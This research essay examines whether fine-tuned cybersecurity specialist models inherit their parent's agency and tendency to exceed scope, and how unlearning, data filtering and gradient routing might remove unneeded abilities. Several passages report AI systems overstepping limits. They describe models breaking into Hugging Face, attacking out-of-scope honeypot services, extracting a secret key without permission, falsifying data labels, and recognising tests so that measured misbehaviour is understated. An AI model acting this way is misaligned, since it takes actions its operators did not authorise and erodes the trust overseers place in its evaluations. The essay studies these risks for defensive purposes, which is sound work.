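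The result shows that a general model can work toward a distant goal for more than a day. The network had automatic protection but no staff to respond to an intrusion, so the result doesn't show that either model could defeat a well-staffed defender. The institute had also disabled the models' safeguards and told them to break in, so the test didn't measure whether they tend to do so without being told.

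Fine-tuning did not remove this capacity. Riley (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* that Irregular found the specialist and Astra broadly comparable, except that the specialist did better on long multistep tasks. One would expect this from training a model to find flaws, since finding them takes many steps. Neither model got past the fully hardened targets in OpenAI's own challenges.

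A specialist fine-tuned for a less active job, such as triage, probably also keeps much of its parent's capacity to act as an agent. Cisco's model kept most of its general abilities through several stages of security training, and a builder who fine-tunes a frontier model on triage verdicts has no reason to expect it to lose its ability to plan. The builder can reasonably assume the specialist is still able to act as an agent and focus most of the testing on whether it tends to do so.

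### The dispute over tendency

The argument that a specialist inherits its parent's tendency to overstep starts with why models overstep. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's safety tests, attributes most misaligned behaviour in coding to overeagerness to finish the task and a habit of reading instructions too permissively. Overeagerness is close to persistence, which developers reward in any model meant to solve difficult problems. On this account, a specialist could leave its scope just by continuing to try after the permitted approaches have failed, even if it has no secret ambition. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, while pursuing a task in one of OpenAI's cyber evaluations.

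Fine-tuning a parent for security may strengthen this habit, because a model finds few flaws if it stops searching early. Penalizing the fine-tuned model for diverging from the parent would also help preserve the habit.

Drexler takes the contrary view that a highly capable system need not have aims of its own. If he is right, a specialist could inherit the parent's skill at planning while its builder supplies a goal that ends with the task. Seeking extra access would then be a fault in the training, which better training could correct.

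The change from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra somewhat supports Drexler. Astra is much more capable, yet it overstepped less often in OpenAI's tests. In one test, the models met a barrier while working in a simulated office, such as a message denying them access. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. In another test, a second model had just refused permission for an action. Sol tried to get past the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by repeating something very similar, while Astra never did. OpenAI built both tests after Astra's training had finished, so Astra could not have trained on them.

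In September, however, the AI Security Institute found that Astra attacked simulated software outside its authorised scope more often than two earlier OpenAI models did, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). A model's tendency to overstep can evidently fall in one situation and rise in another. It may respect a refusal it has just received and still go too far when a difficult task seems to leave permission unclear.

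Drexler argues that capable systems without aims of their own are possible, and that training for bounded tasks tends to produce them. Those who worry about inheritance are asking a partly different question, about particular parent models that developers have trained to finish long and difficult jobs. A defender could accept Drexler's claims about what is possible and still need to find out how their chosen parent behaves.

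A narrow model trained from scratch can still have agency, though its narrowness limits where that agency can act. In every practical sense, a chess program pursues the goal of winning. Over dozens of moves, it gives up pieces for a later advantage and adjusts its plan to what the opponent does. But it can't pursue a goal away from the board, because it represents only positions and can output only moves.

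That limit is reassuring for chess because chess moves have no effect outside the game. It would be less reassuring for a narrow model trained by reinforcement learning to gain administrator rights on Linux machines. Such a model might contain no knowledge of persuasion or money, but its domain would include a large share of the world's servers.

### When fine-tuning changes behaviour outside its subject

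Fine-tuning can also introduce unwanted tendencies that the parent didn't display. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned safety-trained models on examples in which an assistant supplied code containing security vulnerabilities. The models learned to write insecure code, but they also began to give toxic and otherwise harmful answers to prompts unrelated to programming. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up, reports that the effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model for programming.

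For comparison, Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned models on secure code and on insecure code framed as educational. Neither dataset produced the effect. The model trained on the educational version still learned to write flawed code, so the flaws can't be the whole cause. The educational framing changed the code's apparent purpose. An assistant that gives a student a flawed example is being helpful, whereas one that slips the same flaw into somebody's program is careless or malicious. Training seems to have taught the models something about how an assistant behaves in general, and they applied it well beyond code.

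The explanation is unsettled. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* argues that narrow fine-tuning erodes the alignment a model acquired earlier, but the model may instead learn a harmful character and then play it everywhere. If fine-tuning erodes alignment, a builder should worry about any large amount of it and repeat some of the safety training afterwards. If the model is learning a character, the builder should worry more about what the examples imply about the assistant. The comparison groups are evidence against the simplest version of erosion, because training on secure code also changed the weights but didn't have the same effect. They don't rule out that only some kinds of data cause erosion.

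This finding is awkward for defenders because security training data are full of insecure code. Examples of an assistant pointing out flaws show it doing something useful, but examples of it writing working exploits may be closer to the harmful ones unless each makes the authorised purpose clear. By Mayoral-Vilches's rough count, about a fifth of the prompts in his collection of security sessions show an attacker's intent. The result from Betley and colleagues suggests that a builder should leave those sessions out or state the legitimate purpose if there was one, though their experiment didn't involve session records.

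Their test also measured answers to questions rather than long series of actions, so it is better evidence that fine-tuning can change a model's apparent aims than that it makes the model pursue those aims.

### Lost safeguards in CyberLLMInstruct

The sharp fall in resistance to prompt injection that Mayoral-Vilches cited comes from an experiment on security data. ElZemity, Arief and Li (2025) drew the training examples in *CyberLLMInstruct* from technical standards, research papers, hacking competitions and public vulnerability records, and deliberately added malicious material such as phishing campaigns and malware. Malware accounts for 35% of the examples, and phishing and other deception for 25%.

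Researchers fine-tuned seven open-weight models, with 3.8 billion to 70 billion weights, and tested their safety using a framework based on a standard list of ten security risks. Every model became less safe against every type of attack in the test. Yet the fine-tuned models scored as high as 92.5% on CyberMetric's security questions, so a builder who looked only at that score would have concluded that the training had succeeded.

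Because the experiment mixed harmful and harmless examples, it doesn't show what harmless security data alone would have done. ElZemity and colleagues intended the data to work against the models' protections, so the losses may be larger than a careful builder would see.

Mayoral-Vilches instead links the loss to synthetic data, which he contrasts with records of real operators, the kind of data his company supplies. But much of *CyberLLMInstruct* came from real reports and code, which its builders then refined with language models. His collection also contains a great deal of offensive work, so training on it might cause a similar loss.

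A model that has lost its resistance to prompt injection can more easily take on somebody else's aims, even though it has gained none of its own. This is particularly dangerous if a specialist has kept its parent's capacity, because an instruction hidden in a flaw report could then start a long series of actions, where a weaker model would only have produced a wrong verdict. Good results for the parent don't establish that the specialist is resistant. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks, estimated that at least one of 15 attempted injections would succeed in 8.5% of scenarios for Astra, compared with 27.0% for Sol. A specialist fine-tuned from Astra starts with that resistance, but its builder has to measure how much remains.

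There is a theoretical reason to expect some loss. In *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) analyse two ways of fine-tuning a model while trying to keep it safe. They find limits on how well either can work, and examine how those limits depend on the similarity of the data, the overlap between contexts and the shape of the loss function on safety examples.

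A standard approximation gives a rough idea of why the shape matters. Let S(θ) be the loss on safety examples, and suppose the parent's weights θ₀ are at a minimum of S. If fine-tuning changes the weights by a small amount δ, the safety loss rises by about

½ δᵀHδ,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of S at θ₀ and describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. A change in a flat direction costs little safety, while an equally large change in a steep direction may cost a lot. The builder doesn't choose δ directly. But mixing safety examples into the training data, as Cisco did, discourages changes in the steep directions. This protects the model only in situations that resemble those examples, and the approximation fails if fine-tuning moves the weights a long way.

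### OpenAI's honeypot test

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI developed a more direct test of tendency called ExploitGym Honeypot, which uses some of the hardest problems from ExploitGym. In each run, the model has an authorised target, but it could get an answer without solving the problem by attacking a nearby service outside its assignment. A model that stays within its scope keeps working on the target or gives up, however many times it has failed.

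The table shows how often four OpenAI models attacked an out-of-scope service. The figures for the two general models come from Astra's system card, and those for the specialists come from the launch of GPT-6 Cyber two months later.

| Model | Kind of model | Runs with an out-of-scope attack | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | General | 55.4% | Hardest problems, maximum reasoning effort |
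| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Specialist from Sol | 5.51% | No safety instructions |
| GPT-6 Astra | General | 0% | Hardest problems, maximum reasoning effort |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Specialist from Astra | 0.07% | No safety instructions |

Without safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber left the out-of-scope services alone in 99.93% of runs, compared with 94.49% for GPT-5.6-Cyber, so it attacked them nearly 80 times less often. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6 Cyber left the services alone in every run when OpenAI added safety instructions.

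The tenfold drop in Sol's rate and the very slight rise in Astra's can't safely be attributed to fine-tuning. OpenAI selected the general models' problems for their difficulty, and it revised some of its alignment tests in late September, between the two sets of results. Riley and Help Net Security give no scores for Sol or Astra from the later runs, so the effect of fine-tuning on tendency can't be separated from differences in the test. To find out what a specialist inherited, a builder would need to run it and its parent on the same problems, with the same harness and instructions.

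The comparison between the two specialists is more reliable, and a difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. But GPT-6 Cyber had trained on a simulation of the same incident that inspired the test. Some of its high score may come from learning to handle that situation, and its rate might differ with a different temptation.

Astra's result of zero is in one respect better evidence of a general habit, because OpenAI reports that it didn't build honeypot training environments to prepare Astra for the test or to reproduce the incident. It did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. Astra solved the assigned problem in only 1.3% of runs but never took the shortcut. OpenAI cautions that the test covers two planted services during unusually hard challenges, so it provides limited evidence about other work.

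### From a rate per run to the chance of a breach

Even a breach rate of 0.07% can matter, because a defender may run a specialist many thousands of times. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one breach in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, the same formula as for finding a flaw in repeated calls, except that p is now the chance of a breach in a single run. With p = 0.0007, the chance of at least one breach in 1,000 runs is about 50%. In 10,000 runs, a defender should expect about seven breaches, and the chance of seeing none is about one in a thousand. GPT-5.6-Cyber, at 5.51%, would be more likely than not to commit a breach within 13 runs.

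Real runs are unlikely to be independent, because some tasks are more likely to lead to a breach than others. Suppose one task in a thousand provokes a breach 70% of the time and the rest never do. The average rate is still 0.07%, and a defender who gives the model 1,000 different tasks, drawn at random, has about a 50% chance of a breach. But if the defender runs the model 1,000 times on one randomly chosen task, there is only a 0.1% chance that the task is the dangerous one. If it is, the model would commit about 700 breaches. Testers should therefore report which tasks led to breaches as well as the overall rate.

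The honeypot rate also doesn't apply directly to ordinary work. OpenAI chose very hard problems and placed a tempting service beside them, while a triage service mostly handles reports it can settle, so its rate per run is probably lower. But a real network contains many services that nobody designed as a test, and one breach there may do much more harm than in a laboratory.

### What zero breaches can show

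Suppose a specialist completes n independent test runs without a breach. Its true rate might still be above zero, since a model with breach rate p has probability (1 − p)ⁿ of passing all n runs. The usual method finds the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If a test of n trials finds no cases, the rule of three gives 3/n as an upper limit on the rate with 95% confidence. The last column of the table shows why such a result may not be very reassuring.

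| Test runs without a breach | Upper limit on the breach rate | Chance of a breach in the next 1,000 runs, at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | Nearly 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 26% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 3% |

The limit is the highest rate reasonably consistent with the test results, so the true rate may be far lower. But a defender who plans 1,000 runs and wants to be confident that none will involve a breach needs a test with many times that number of runs.

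The same reasoning applies to GPT-6 Cyber's perfect score with safety instructions. The launch coverage doesn't give the number of runs, but the 0.07% breach rate without instructions implies at least 1,334, because a single breach in fewer runs would round to 0.08% or more. If OpenAI also made about 1,334 runs with instructions, a model whose breach rate was still 0.07% would have had a 39% chance of a perfect score, so the instructions might have made no difference. If OpenAI made ten times as many, that chance would fall below one in 10,000, and the perfect score would be strong evidence that the instructions helped.

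A large enough number of runs can show whether a rare behaviour has changed. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task in which it could falsify data labels, and it did so in 17 of 10,000 runs. When the prompt also explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause, Astra falsified no labels in 20,000 runs, compared with the 34 runs expected at the original rate. The explanation therefore almost certainly changed Astra's behaviour, and the rate of falsification with the explanation included is probably below 0.015%.

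Instructions can matter much less for a model that already behaves well. OpenAI tested its models on simulated office work with many ways to cause harm by accident, such as sending data to the wrong person. A policy explaining when to ask the user for approval reduced Sol's rate of unwanted outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%, but Astra's only from 3.4% to 3.0%.

### When a model recognises the test

All of these calculations assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in use. If it recognises a test and behaves better because of it, the measured rate will be too low. Let a be the share of runs in which this happens, and let p be the breach rate when the model doesn't recognise a test. The measured rate is then

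(1 − a)p.

If a is one half, a measured rate of 0.07% corresponds to 0.14% in real use. If the test finds no breaches, only the unrecognised runs provide information, so the upper limit on the rate rises from 3/n to 3/((1 − a)n). A tester could compensate for a moderate value of a by making more runs, but the number needed grows without limit as a approaches one.

The planted temptation may reveal the test. Suppose a model recognizes a test in only half of all runs, but in every run where it notices an easy target suspiciously close to an impossible problem. The runs meant to measure its tendency to give in to temptation would then measure only its ability to spot a honeypot.

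Apollo found remarks about being tested in the reasoning of 50.6% of Astra's samples at maximum effort. At the next lower setting, the figure was 41.1%, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. Given this awareness and the three-day testing period, Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment.

Astra's reasoning about the honeypot test mostly concerned whether the problem was deliberately impossible, while Sol's also covered how the honeypot was constructed. This is somewhat reassuring about Astra, since suspecting that a problem has no solution is different from knowing that a nearby service is a trap. But OpenAI found that Astra has more control than Sol over what it writes in its reasoning, and can do harder tasks without writing any. Its written reasoning may therefore understate how often it recognises a test.

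Recognizing an artificial environment can also make a model behave worse, because it may be careless if it thinks nothing real is at stake. OpenAI warns about this too. A breach in a simulation is then weaker evidence about real use, but a defender can't dismiss it, because the model might mistake a real system for a simulation and be careless there too.

### Replaying ordinary work

Building a test from work that people actually requested can make it harder to recognise as a test. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its employees' use of Codex, its coding agent. For each task, it kept the conversation up to a certain point and had Sol and Astra each continue from there, while a language model imitated the tools. A monitoring model then graded the severity of any misaligned behaviour.

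Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, or about one in 1,600 tasks, and Sol received 73. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of tasks, well below the rates Apollo found. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed such awareness, Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. A model comparing Astra's simulated sessions with the originals mistook the simulation for the real one 42.6% of the time, fairly close to the 50% expected from guessing.

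The replay is less reliable than the honeypot test in one respect, because its monitor judged misalignment from the model's reasoning, while a break-in in the honeypot test is visible in the model's actions. Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than that of earlier models, so some of the drop in flags may be due to misbehaviour the monitor missed.

The details are more useful to a defender than the total. Astra was flagged for searching for credentials more often than Sol, although most other kinds of flags were less common. In one serious case, an employee asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read messages, without asking for permission. A triage service that can't open the code it needs could easily end up in a similar situation.

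An organisation can apply the same method to a specialist and its parent, using its own past reports in place of Codex tasks. If serious failures occur once in 1,600 tasks, it would need to replay about 4,800 reports to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. An organisation that receives 50 reports a day would collect that many in a little over three months, and could reuse them for each new model it considered.

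## Removing abilities the specialist does not need

A breach does less harm if the specialist has few abilities beyond those its job requires. A triage service, for instance, does not need knowledge of virology. If a builder could remove such knowledge from a frontier model, the fine-tuned specialist would be more like a narrow model trained from scratch.

### Why fine-tuning leaves old abilities in place

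Ordinary fine-tuning mostly changes which abilities a model uses. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied this in small networks whose abilities they knew exactly. One network had learned to count how often the letter "a" appears in a string. The researchers then fine-tuned it to count "b", using strings in which "b" appeared exactly once more than "a". The network could get every answer right by counting "a" as before and adding one.

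Jain and colleagues call such an addition a wrapper. If f is the old ability and g is the small change, the fine-tuned network computes g(f(x)). They traced the wrapper to 5 to 15 neurons, and the count of "a" was still present in the network's intermediate values. The old ability survived best at the low learning rates normally used in fine-tuning, where each training step changes the weights only slightly. Higher rates altered the network more.

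They found a similar result in a language model that writes children's stories. After they fine-tuned it to avoid plot twists, 12% of its stories had one, the same share as a model that had never trained on twists. But when both models then trained on stories with twists, the fine-tuned one learned to write them faster. After 30 steps, 56% of its stories had a twist, compared with 31% for the other model.

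Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) later confirmed this and identified the cause more precisely in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained one model on English and Korean and another on English alone, then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs in both languages until the two behaved almost identically. When both were later trained on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. A third model, which started from random weights and copied the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The bilingual model's advantage therefore came from its starting weights, and no test of its outputs would have revealed it.

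A defender therefore cannot rely on specialising a parent model to narrow it. A specialist could fail every question about virology and still retain most of what it needs to answer them. Specialising can also make unwanted abilities easier to elicit. Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026), in *Exclusive Unlearning*, fine-tuned four small general models on medical instructions. All four became more likely to answer harmful questions, although the training was not meant to teach them to.

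### Filtering the data before training

The surest way to keep knowledge of a subject out of a model is to leave that subject out of its training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with biology that could be relevant to weapons. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same data.

The filter has two stages. A simple program first checks each document against a list of suspect terms, and more than 90% of documents pass without further review. A small language model then reads the remaining documents and decides which to exclude. The strictest version skips the second stage and drops every document the first stage flags, which removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents. Filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training.

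The filtered models scored near chance on the harder form of the biology test, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the missing biology, more than ten times as much training as models with the best safeguards added after training could resist. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a very large amount in absolute terms. They expect suitable text to be harder to obtain than computing power, since the dataset they used and the tests together cost their makers more than $200,000.

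A defender has more reason to care about harmless further training, because building the specialist requires it. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to disrupt its processing of unwanted material. When they trained the models further on Wikipedia text unrelated to weapons, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models did not regain the missing knowledge. A builder who suppresses a subject and then fine-tunes on flaw reports could therefore undo the suppression without noticing.

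The main drawback of filtering training data is that it also removes useful text. One classifier from the *Deep Ignorance* project caught 98% of the hazardous biology, but fewer than half of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, reduce this loss by filtering individual tokens, since an otherwise harmless article may contain only a few revealing sentences. They tried to remove medicine while keeping biology. Their largest model had 1.8 billion weights, and a model trained on unfiltered data could match its performance on medical text with about 1/7,000 of the computing. When they filtered whole documents instead, the fraction was about 1/30. The filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams and showed no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects.

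Both filters became more effective as the models grew, which is encouraging, but even the largest had only 1.8 billion weights, far below frontier size. The larger obstacle is that filtering requires control of pretraining. Defenders who start from someone else's finished model can use a filtered one only if a developer offers it.

### Unlearning after training

Unlearning works on a finished model and costs far less than pretraining. Most methods combine a loss that makes the model worse on examples to forget with one that keeps it good on examples to retain. Lee and colleagues tested three, which differ in how they make the model worse:

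- Gradient difference minimises L_retain − L_forget, so training lowers the probability of the unwanted text.
- Maximum entropy trains the model to spread its probability evenly over all possible tokens when it meets unwanted material.
- Representation misdirection, or RMU, pushes the model's internal values in a random direction when it reads that material.

Removal methods vary a good deal in how much they damage the abilities meant to be kept. In one test, the goal was to remove a model's ability to multiply and divide but keep its ability to add and subtract. After the maximum entropy method was applied, the model got 80% of addition and subtraction problems right and 1.3% of multiplication and division problems. With RMU, the figures were 62% and 6.8%, so RMU did more damage to the wanted abilities and removed less of the unwanted ones.

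None of the three lasted, as each model quickly regained the missing ability with a little further training, which the wrapper account predicts. A survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), concludes that no current method reliably makes a model truly forget when an adversary may have access to it. It also notes that nobody can yet certify that the knowledge is gone from an unlearned model and not just hidden.

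These methods also require the builder to list what the model should forget. That is impractical for a defender who wants to keep one subject and lose everything else. Sasaki and colleagues reverse the task by listing only what to keep. They minimise

λ · E[log p(x)] + (1 − λ) · E[−log p(y)],

where x is text that the model itself generates, y is text from the subject to keep, and p is the probability the model gives each. The first term makes the model uncertain about its own output, which serves as a sample of everything it knows. The second is ordinary fine-tuning. The constant λ balances the two. When the finished model is close to guessing at random, the surrounding software returns a fixed refusal.

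When medicine was the subject to keep, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded at most 1% of the time, even when requests used known tricks to get past safeguards. With fine-tuning alone, those tricks worked in up to 60% of attempts. The quality of free-form medical answers was about the same under both methods. Some medical knowledge was lost. The largest model's average on medical multiple-choice questions fell from 50.6% to 47.5%, although Sasaki and colleagues describe the retained abilities as equal to or better than the original.

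This method is the closest published match to what a defender of a narrow service wants, but its success rates measure what the model does when asked, and the wrapper experiments show how misleading that can be. Its forgetting loss is also very similar to maximum entropy, whose effect wore off quickly in tests by Lee and colleagues. Until someone shows otherwise, a builder should expect the model to relearn the forgotten subjects with further training.

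The method also needs retained examples that cover the whole job, because training targets anything they leave out for removal. Examples might fully cover a job like sorting documents into fixed categories, but they would not fully cover incident investigation, where the next case may need knowledge that no earlier case did.

### Distilling an unlearned model into a fresh one

The Korean experiment suggests that, if the hidden ability stays in the old weights, the builder can avoid it by training new weights to copy the suppressed model's outputs. Lee and colleagues first use unlearning to suppress the unwanted ability in a teacher model, then train a randomly initialised student to match the teacher's next-token probabilities. The student learns only from the teacher's outputs, which no longer show the unwanted ability.

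Students made this way regained the missing ability much more slowly than their teachers. In some tests, they were nearly as slow as a model trained from scratch on filtered data. The result depends on how well the first step worked, so a student of the RMU model did worse in the arithmetic test.

Training a whole new model is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old one and repairing it. They start the student from

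θ = (1 − α)θ_s + αβN,

where θ_s holds the suppressed model's weights, N is random noise, and β sets the noise level. With α at zero, nothing changes. With α and β both at one, the student starts from scratch. Larger values of α made the removal more durable but required more training to repair the damage. At the strongest setting, the method matched the durability of perfect filtering with 60–80% of the computing needed to retrain on filtered data. The builder had to label only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

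Those results come from small models and artificial tasks. Lee and colleagues also tested the method on Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with 2 billion weights, using questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity. In both subjects, the removal lasted longer than with unlearning alone, but the model's average score for general knowledge was 4.88% lower, and some rival methods achieved a similar balance. Lee and colleagues attribute the lower score to the short repair phase, which used 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining. A developer with the original data and more computing power could probably do better, but a defender with neither would have to accept the loss.

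### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Distillation can also pass on unintended traits. In 2025, Alex Cloud and other researchers reported that a student that shares its teacher's starting weights acquires the teacher's traits from data that contain no reference to them, an effect they call subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers prompt the teacher to be obsessed with cats, then have it continue number sequences. A student fine-tuned on those numbers sometimes picks up the obsession and mentions cats in its replies.

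The effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Researchers have also found it in two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4B-it. Reading the training data wouldn't reveal the problem, because the numbers contain no mention of cats.

Different starting weights may explain why subliminal learning transfers traits even though distillation can fail to transfer abilities. The students that did not learn Korean started from random weights. In subliminal learning, the student and teacher start from the same weights, so a small adjustment that produces a trait in one can plausibly produce it in the other. A preference for cats is also a much smaller change than learning a language.

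A small specialist distilled from a frontier model usually can't share its teacher's starting weights, because the two differ in size. This is true of Cisco's Llama model, which learned from examples generated with Google's Gemini, and Dobrovolskyi's Qwen model, which learned partly from GPT-4. Their builders still have to check the examples for visible unwanted traits. If Gemini's examples had shown an agent exceeding its permissions, the Llama model could have learned to do the same by imitation.

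The risk is greater when a developer fine-tunes a model on outputs from another version of the same model. If a company generates triage examples with a frontier model that tends to overstep its scope, then trains a specialist from the same weights, the specialist might learn to overstep even if the company removes every example of it. The damage-and-repair method might carry the same risk, since its student keeps part of the teacher's weights. For Gemma, α was 0.25 and the researchers added no noise, so the student started as a scaled-down copy of its teacher.

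*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes subliminal learning to LoRA. If that is right, a builder could reduce the risk by training all the weights. The explanation is hard to check for OpenAI's models because the company doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. Until the question is settled, a builder can avoid the problem by taking examples from an unrelated model family.

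### Putting knowledge where it can be removed

A developer can also prepare during pretraining to remove an ability later. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to control which weights learn from which data. Training normally computes a gradient, the direction in which to adjust each weight, and applies it to the whole network. Gradient routing blocks some of those adjustments so that examples from a chosen subject mainly change one region, which the developer can then delete.

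In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) refined the method and used it to remove biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. They set aside a small part of each layer for biology. Training on articles labelled as biology updated only that part. They switched the biology part off while training on some of the other articles, so the rest of the network learned to work without it. They trained the whole network normally on the remaining articles. After training, they set the biology weights to zero.

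Labelling mistakes matter less than with filtering, because once the biology part of the model starts to specialise, unlabelled biology text also tends to change that part more than the rest. In a related test with English and Spanish, the training data included 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish. After removal, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on fewer than a million tokens of it.

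The table shows how much more biology text each version of the Wikipedia model needed to match a model that had learned biology normally.

| How the researchers limited biology | Biology text needed to catch up |
|---|---|
| Unlearning with RMU | 13 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment articles | 92 million tokens |
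| Routing biology to removable weights | 92 million tokens |

Routing matched the strictest filter while keeping more of what the model learned from medicine and chemistry. The extra computing needed for the same general performance was modest, about 5% or 6%. But Shilov and colleagues measured only how well the model predicts text. They describe the work as a proof of concept because their models were too small for meaningful tests of dangerous abilities.

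A single training run can also produce several removable modules. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, add small modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Each layer's output is

h_out = Σᵢ mᵢ Eᵢ(h_in),

where E₁ is the general part, the other Eᵢ are the modules, and the operator sets each mᵢ to one or zero. The general part is always on. The operator can choose any combination of modules without retraining. Supplying five versions this way took a fifth of the computing that five separately filtered models would need.

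The results stayed close to those of data filtering in models with up to 5 billion weights, and the models relearned the removed subjects less readily than after unlearning. The durability test was fairly mild, with about half a million tokens of further training. Roland and colleagues warn that even filtered models should partly recover the removed subjects with substantially more training.

Developers with an existing model may eventually have a similar option. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) proposes adding new experts to models already divided into experts, as Microsoft's security model is, and moving hazardous knowledge into the new ones. Developers would give authorised defenders the full model and the public a version without the added experts.

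### Removing a tendency

Knowledge is easier to remove from a model than a habit is. O'Brien and colleagues noticed that filtering training data worked well for scientific facts, while other researchers had found it unreliable for toxic language or willingness to help with harmful requests. O'Brien's team suggests that a fact is precise and comes from a small share of the training documents, whereas a model can show a tendency without any precise knowledge. If so, a developer couldn't expect to remove a habit of exceeding permissions by filtering out stories about disobedient machines.

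Gradient routing may be more useful here. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies it during reinforcement learning to models with up to 8 billion weights. The model learns through two adapters, one to keep and one to discard. When a detector flags unintended behaviour, training blocks the update to the first adapter and doubles the update to the second, so the overall pressure to learn stays the same. Discarding the second adapter is meant to remove the behaviour.

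In a triage service, the behaviour might be a search for credentials that nobody supplied. The builder would need a detector that recognises such searches during training. The method addresses habits that form during that training, so it protects less against a habit the parent model already had.

### The attack knowledge a defender has to keep

Most of these experiments remove a subject that the model can do without. A security specialist can likewise lose virology or nuclear physics, but it needs to understand how an intruder could use a flaw in order to judge the flaw's severity or check that a patch works. Under the access-control schemes, the cybersecurity module would stay switched on for defenders.

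*CyberDualEval* (2026) splits each of its 430 security tasks into three phases. Security analysis explains what the flaw is and where it comes from. A proof of concept is a minimal input or procedure that shows the flaw is real, for example by crashing the program. An exploit turns the flaw into something an attacker can use. Triage needs the analysis and often the proof of concept, so a builder might try to remove only the ability to write exploits.

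Filtering and routing would both need labels for that division, and public sources don't supply them consistently. *CyberDualEval* notes that software repositories often use "proof of concept" and "exploit" interchangeably. The abilities may also be too close to separate. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) states that defensive tasks such as patch verification and intrusion detection share foundations with automated exploitation. It warns that unlearning the hazardous abilities can damage the benign ones because both use the same weights.

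*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports a more hopeful result. Its method greatly reduced a model's performance on questions about offensive cybersecurity, with minimal effect on general knowledge or ordinary computing. That is useful for a general assistant, but it doesn't show that defensive skills would survive the training. A triage specialist would need many of the answers that were removed.

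Even perfect filtering can leave much of an ability intact when the remaining data teach similar skills. Roland and colleagues trained a model on children's stories but left out every story in certain categories, such as those about a deadline. On the missing stories, it still performed as well as a model trained on all the stories had after about 65% of its training, presumably because most of what makes one story predictable applies to others. Ordinary programming may likewise teach a model much of what it needs to write exploits. If Anthropic is right that its Mythos model's security skill came from general coding and reasoning, a builder could delete every document about attacks and the model might still work out how to carry one out.

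The specialist's input also supplies attack knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues gave their models a passage containing the biology that had been filtered out of their training data, and the models used it well. A triage service regularly reads similar passages about attacks in flaw reports. Circuit breaking stopped models from using unwanted information in their input, but a triage model with that safeguard couldn't use the information it needs to assess the reports.

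For other subjects, the same finding helps the defender. An investigator's model could lack detailed knowledge of medicine or finance, and the operator could supply it through retrieval when a case requires it.

### Which breadth the reasoning depends on

Removing only unrelated subjects may still weaken the specialist. In the parity experiment by Michaud and colleagues, hard skills depended on simpler ones. If the same is true of frontier models, some of their skill at following a long chain of cause and effect may come from subjects that look irrelevant to software, and nobody knows which subjects those are.

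Neither O'Brien and colleagues nor Rathi and Radford found that removing one subject made a model worse at unrelated ones. But related subjects can be affected: when Shilov and colleagues filtered out biology articles, the model became worse at predicting text about medicine, chemistry and the environment. These tests mostly measured knowledge and text prediction in small models, so they are weak evidence on whether a frontier model could lose a subject and still carry out a two-day investigation.

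Removable modules would make it easier to study which abilities the specialist needs. With four modules, the operator can run 16 versions of one model on the same flaw reports and see which combinations change the verdicts. If the service does equally well without virology, nuclear physics and the rare programming language, the builder can leave all three out. The test covers only subjects that the developer separated during pretraining, and four subjects are a small part of what a frontier model knows.

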